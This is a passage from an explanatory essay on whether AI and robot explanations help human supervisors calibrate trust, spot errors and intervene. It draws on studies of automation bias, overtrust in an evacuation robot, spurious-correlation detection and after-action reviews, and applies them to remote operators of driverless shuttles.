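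The description of the failure may be more useful than either number. Three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 15% and 95%, and a robot with a true rate of 80% would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of such trials. Five attempts are therefore too few to show much about whether the robot's estimate is too high. The owner can learn from the overturned carton what to expect if the robot fails, and that spilling corn would be less trouble than spilling milk.

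### When an explanation is likely to help

The evidence for explanations is strongest when a person has formed a wrong belief about the robot and cannot correct it by watching. The cyclist test is the clearest example, because every successful stop seemed to confirm the wrong belief. The benefit should be much smaller when the robot does what anyone would expect. A passenger on an uneventful ride has no mistaken prediction to correct, and explanations brought no significant benefit when the scouting robot never erred.

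The person also needs a chance to use what they have learned. CW-Net's drivers could approach the cone again with a better idea of what would happen. If the driverless shuttle stops at a wet patch once, a message on the operator's screen draws his attention away from eleven other vehicles. If it stops there every rainy morning, one explanation after his shift could improve his predictions for months without distracting him while he works. Paleja and colleagues' results suggest giving a new operator a short phrase during the shift and letting an experienced one switch it off.

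An explanation helps people decide when to rely on a robot only if it helps them tell whether the robot is right this time. "Approaching stopped vehicle" does this only because the driver can look through the windscreen and see an empty road. At night, or on a remote operator's blurred video, people could still use the same words to predict that the car was about to stop, but they couldn't check whether it should.

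## Do explanations help supervisors notice errors and intervene?

Even with a clear view of the street, a remote operator can prevent a crash only if he notices that something is wrong, understands it well enough to choose a response, decides to overrule the vehicle, and acts in time. An explanation can help with one of these steps but delay another, because reading it takes seconds he may need for braking.

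### A time budget

Suppose the driverless shuttle is travelling at 30 kilometres an hour, or 8.3 metres a second, when a pedestrian it has not detected comes into view 50 metres ahead. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 8.3² ÷ (2 × 3), or about 11.6 metres, to stop. It must therefore start braking within 38.4 metres, or 4.6 seconds. The other times in this table are invented but plausible, and the last row assumes people read four words a second.

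| | Operator watching this shuttle | Operator watching another shuttle | Shuttle stopped and asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 4.6 s | 4.6 s | 30 s |
| Delay in video and commands | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | 0.3 s |
| Noticing | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Deciding and pressing a button | 1.5 s | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Left for reading | 1.8 s, or 7 words | None | 25.2 s, or 100 words |

A display that shows the shuttle's confidence, which sensors agree, their weaknesses and what would change the shuttle's decision might be 27 words long. The operator would need almost seven seconds to read it, while the shuttle travelled 56 metres. The same display would suit a shuttle that has stopped and is waiting for permission to move.

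An operator who divides his attention equally among a dozen shuttles watches each one only a twelfth of the time, so he depends on alerts. But a shuttle that has not detected a pedestrian cannot alert him to that pedestrian. If he is looking at another shuttle at that moment, he will intervene too late, even if he has no explanation to read.

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, divide the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice without checking it, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An explanation attached to an alert or a recommendation can prevent only errors of commission.

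### People who saw a robot fail and followed it anyway

Noticing an error does not always lead people to act on it. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire to test whether people would follow a robot that had recently performed badly. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and travelled in a circle twice.

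The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot directed them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked exit they had come in through. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. That half was only 13 people, but since all of them followed the robot, we can be 95% confident that at least 79% of similar people would.

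Robinette and colleagues also tested other kinds of failure. In one version, the robot stopped moving on the way to the room and an experimenter told the volunteers it had broken down. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 people across all the tests followed the robot, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow it were therefore all among the 16 people in these additional tests. When the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

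The robot gave no explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they would have helped. It does show that people can have evidence that a robot is unreliable and still follow it. Following it was not entirely foolish, because a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting might still know where the fire is. Georgia Tech reports that in earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. The researchers suspect that time pressure made the robot seem like an authority.

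To change people's minds, an explanation would have needed to cast doubt on the instruction itself, for example "I can't tell where the fire is." The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes Robinette and colleagues as saying that robots in dangerous situations must either always work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning".

### Finding a flaw nobody suspects

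If the robot can't detect its own fault, a person has to find it without knowing what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help with this, using image classifiers rather than robots. They trained some classifiers to rely on a shortcut. For example, they added a hospital's tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a classifier estimating age could use the tag and ignore the bones. They counted a classifier as faulty only if adding the shortcut to other images made it give the associated answer more than 85% of the time.

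In the part of the study that involved people, 200 participants assessed classifiers that identified dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend each classifier for use. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw heat maps, scores for how much it relied on various concepts, or the training images that had influenced it most. The researchers warned one group that the classifiers might rely on shortcuts and did not warn the other. These are the median ratings:

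| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the types of explanation tested, only the concept scores led people to reject the faulty classifier, and only when people had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that such explanations can confirm a visible shortcut that somebody already suspects, but are unreliable for finding one.

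Participants' ratings were slightly more encouraging. Among people who had no warning, heat maps and concept scores lowered the faulty classifier's rating from 4 to 3 but left the sound one's at 4. A neutral rating wouldn't stop a company from releasing the classifier, but it might prompt another test. The training images were less useful, because people who saw them gave both classifiers the same rating.

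The study also shows why unsuspected faults are hard to find. If the images an engineer inspects don't contain the shortcut, a faulty classifier's explanations may look much like a sound one's. The shuttle's engineer could study explanations from a hundred dry days and learn nothing about how the shuttle responds to wet asphalt. Concept scores are similarly limited because they cover only the concepts somebody thought to include. Heat maps can also raise false alarms. They often highlighted the hospital tag even when the classifier was not using it, so an engineer who suspected the tag might have rejected a sound classifier.

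*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges how Adebayo and colleagues measured success and offers a score that can be compared across types of explanation. It finds that explanations often contain considerable information about an unsuspected shortcut, but in a form that people often can't perceive. Software might therefore be able to scan explanations for signs of a fault and flag some for an engineer to examine. This would help more before a shuttle goes into service than during a ride.

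### Explanations of single decisions

Operators usually have a narrower task than engineers, since they only need to know whether the machine is wrong this time. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues studied this in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (2026), using software that assessed job applicants. Their 218 participants read six CVs and rated from 0 to 100 how well each applicant would suit the role of insurance and finance clerk. The software's scores were accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three.

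Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five factors, such as grades and work experience, had affected the score. The researchers designed the charts to expose the errors. In one, an applicant's final grade counted strongly against him, although his CV showed that it was above average. Anyone who compared the chart with the CV should have realised that the score was wrong.

Participants noticed some of the errors. Their ratings differed from the software's by an average of 26.9 points when it was wrong and 14.7 when it was right. But the charts did not make the wrong scores seem more surprising, and people who saw the charts stayed closer to those scores than people who did not. The charts made no significant difference for accurate scores. Seeing the charts also made people feel they understood the software better.

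The harmful effect was small and came from an exploratory analysis, although the researchers had noted in advance that explanations might persuade people instead of informing them. All the errors were in the same direction, and only about 40% of the participants had experience of selecting applicants. Even so, the conditions were unusually favourable for explanations, because the evidence was on the same page and nobody was in a hurry. Giving people an explanation they can check is therefore not enough if they don't check it.

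*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people follow a system without consulting evidence that is easy to find, from strong automation bias, in which they follow it even though they know about the evidence against it. Many of the people who rated job applicants may have shown the weak kind. The volunteers who had seen the guide robot go wrong were closer to the strong kind, so pointing out its earlier mistake would have told them nothing new.

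Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 experiments on automation bias or overreliance, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often fail to improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. People were less complacent about wrong advice when they put more effort into checking it.

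The review covers only peer-reviewed journal articles from 2015 to April 2025. It excludes conference papers, a major outlet for research on robots, so Robinette and colleagues' experiment would not have qualified. Few of the review's findings therefore apply directly to a person supervising a robot. But its conclusion about effort suggests that supervisors need both a reason and a method for working through an explanation.

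### A procedure for finding faults

Researchers at Oregon State University reached a similar view after trying to find the best way to explain an AI that played strategy games. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) summarises their first study, in which 124 people saw heat maps, charts of the AI's expected rewards, both or neither. Only people who saw both described the AI's reasoning significantly better than those who saw neither. How well participants predicted the AI's next move varied greatly from one situation to another, whichever explanation they had.

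The researchers then turned to how people used explanations, adapting the *after-action review*, a debriefing method the US Army devised in the 1970s. A facilitator explains the setting and the AI's objective. For each decision, the reviewer considers what should happen, describes what did happen and why, and writes down what to learn from it. The reviewer then draws lessons from all the decisions together. Predicting first matters because someone who has committed to an answer is less likely to accept whatever the AI does.

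In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested the procedure with 65 people who had experience of strategy games but no training in AI. The AI played a game based on StarCraft II and chose its moves by predicting how the game would develop after each option. Everyone saw these predictions as a branching diagram. The diagrams for two decisions contained ten errors between them. In one error, the AI predicted that its opponent would have two new soldiers of one type in the next round, even though the opponent's only building for producing them could make just one per round.

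About half of the participants searched the diagrams however they liked. The others followed the review procedure. They explained the AI's move and suggested changes before they saw the diagram, then examined it row by row and answered set questions about each problem they found.

| | Free search | After-action review |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 6.3 | 13.2 |
| Share of the ten errors found | 8.0% | 23.3% |
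| Share of reports that identified one of the errors | 11.6% | 17.9% |

People who followed the procedure found almost three times as many errors, and a larger share of their reports were correct. Khanna and colleagues also say that these people were almost six times as likely to find any given error, but that figure compares odds, not probabilities, so readers could easily overestimate the improvement.

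People who followed the procedure spent significantly longer on the task, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time rather than from the questions. The experiment shows that people with the same explanation can differ greatly in how many errors they find, but it had no group without explanations, so it does not show how much the diagrams themselves helped.

Even the better group missed more than three-quarters of the errors, although the study made errors easier to find. The researchers told participants to look for problems, told them that the AI would lose, and exaggerated some errors because people in earlier trials had rarely spotted them. Participants also had 10 to 40 minutes for each decision. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 6,000 decisions in a ten-minute shuttle ride would take one person 1,000 hours.

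A shuttle company could still use the procedure to review a few decisions after each shift. A reviewer would watch a recording up to a junction or a sudden stop, write down what the shuttle should do next, and then see what it did and why. If the reviewer writes "drive on" and then sees that the shuttle braked for a pedestrian who wasn't there, they have found a fault that a busy operator might have dismissed as caution. But if the company reviewed only sudden stops, it would miss cases in which the shuttle overlooked a person and happened not to hit them.

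### What to tell people, and when

Some explanations are short enough to use while a vehicle is moving. Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, studied drivers in a simulated car that could brake by itself. Just before it braked, a voice described the action ("The car is braking"), gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), did both, or said nothing. Drivers who heard only about the action drove poorly. Drivers preferred to hear the reason, and those who heard it drove better. Those who heard both drove most safely but also had more negative feelings.

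A driver who hears "Obstacle ahead" knows where to look, which she could not learn just from feeling the car brake. The message takes only about a second to hear. But the experiment measured how well people cooperated with the car, not whether they could notice when it gave a false reason.

Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What and When to Explain?*, used mixed reality to show visual explanations to passengers in a vehicle on real roads. Each passenger saw what the vehicle had detected, what it was paying attention to, or both. The explanations appeared either throughout the ride or only in risky situations. Showing what the vehicle had detected improved passengers' trust, sense of safety and awareness of their surroundings without adding to their mental effort, even though it didn't explain why the vehicle drove as it did. Limiting explanations to risky situations seemed useful mainly when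 passengers felt overwhelmed.

These passengers did not have to supervise the vehicle, so the study can't show whether they would have intervened correctly. A display of detected objects can help an operator notice what the software has missed. If a woman is visible on the video but has no box around her, he can see the problem without reading any text. Showing the display only at risky moments could remove this advantage. If the same perception software estimates the risk, the display will stay off when the software misses her.

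Explanations can also help people supervise several robots when they have time to compare plans. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), people directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles with advice from a software agent. The agent recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission, and it was wrong in three missions out of eight because it lacked outside information, such as what the commander wanted. People performed better when the agent revealed more about its reasoning, predictions and uncertainty, and they did not take longer or report a heavier workload.

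That is encouraging, although an adviser that is wrong in three missions out of eight gives people good reason to stay alert. A shuttle's operator might see hundreds of correct decisions between errors. He also has to consider the other vehicles waiting for him. Suppose stopped shuttles from a large fleet send him requests at random times, on average one every 50 seconds, and each takes him about 35 seconds. He is then busy 70% of the time. A standard queueing formula gives the average wait before he starts on a request:

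wait = share of time busy × time per request ÷ (1 − share of time busy).

The average wait here is 0.7 × 35 ÷ 0.3, or 82 seconds. If an explanation adds seven seconds of reading to each request and saves the supervisor no work, the average wait rises to 221 seconds. If it saves enough investigation to cut the time spent on each request to 25 seconds, the average wait also falls to 25 seconds. A few seconds per request therefore matter much more in a busy control room than to one person studying one shuttle, so an experiment with a single vehicle would miss most of this effect.

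### Whether requiring a supervisor makes a robot safer

The European Union's AI Act and many other rules require human oversight of automated systems. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for government use of AI in the United States. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggests that people can't. He adds that the promise of oversight makes faulty algorithms look acceptable and lets the agencies and companies behind them avoid responsibility.

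Green writes about government algorithms, but the same thing could happen with a shuttle. Suppose a shuttle makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and its operator catches half of them, so that one gets past him every 2,000 hours. If a city accepts a shuttle that makes three times as many errors because he is there, and he still catches half, one will get past him every 667 hours. People on the street would be safer with the better shuttle and no operator, since they would then face one error every 1,000 hours.

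Defenders of human oversight can reply that supervisors often fail because their employers give them an impossible job. According to Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green himself told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review. A company can change this by giving each operator fewer shuttles, training operators on the faults that reviewers have found, and promising not to punish them for unnecessary stops. The Oregon State experiment supports this reply, since detection was much better with a structured procedure and more time.

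The reply works well for a stopped shuttle or a review after the shift, because an employer can allow more time for both. It works less well for a moving vehicle, because an employer can extend the 4.6 seconds before the shuttle has to brake only by making it drive more slowly or detect danger sooner. Training may shorten an operator's reaction time, but it can't help him see a pedestrian on a screen he isn't watching. In such cases, money is better spent on a second safety system that brakes by itself than on an explanation.

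The two sides could agree that nobody should assume supervisors are effective without testing them. Walter (2023) argues that people should monitor AI only where evidence shows that their monitoring prevents harm in that case. He cites an online experiment in which participants failed to identify and improve an algorithm's wrong recommendations. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* calls for the law to require tests of human oversight. Green would go further and require agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

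A shuttle company could run this kind of test by inserting simulated faults into an operator's normal shift without telling him when. If he caught all 30 of 30 faults, the company could be 95% confident that he would miss fewer than about 10% of similar ones. The faults would have to be rare, because an operator who encounters one every few minutes will watch more closely than he does on an ordinary day.

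Testing whether an explanation helps takes more work. If the explanation raised the share of faults caught from 60% to 80%, the company would need about 80 staged faults with the explanation and 80 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would also have to count unnecessary stops, because an operator who halts every shuttle at the slightest doubt would catch every fault but cause more rear-end collisions.
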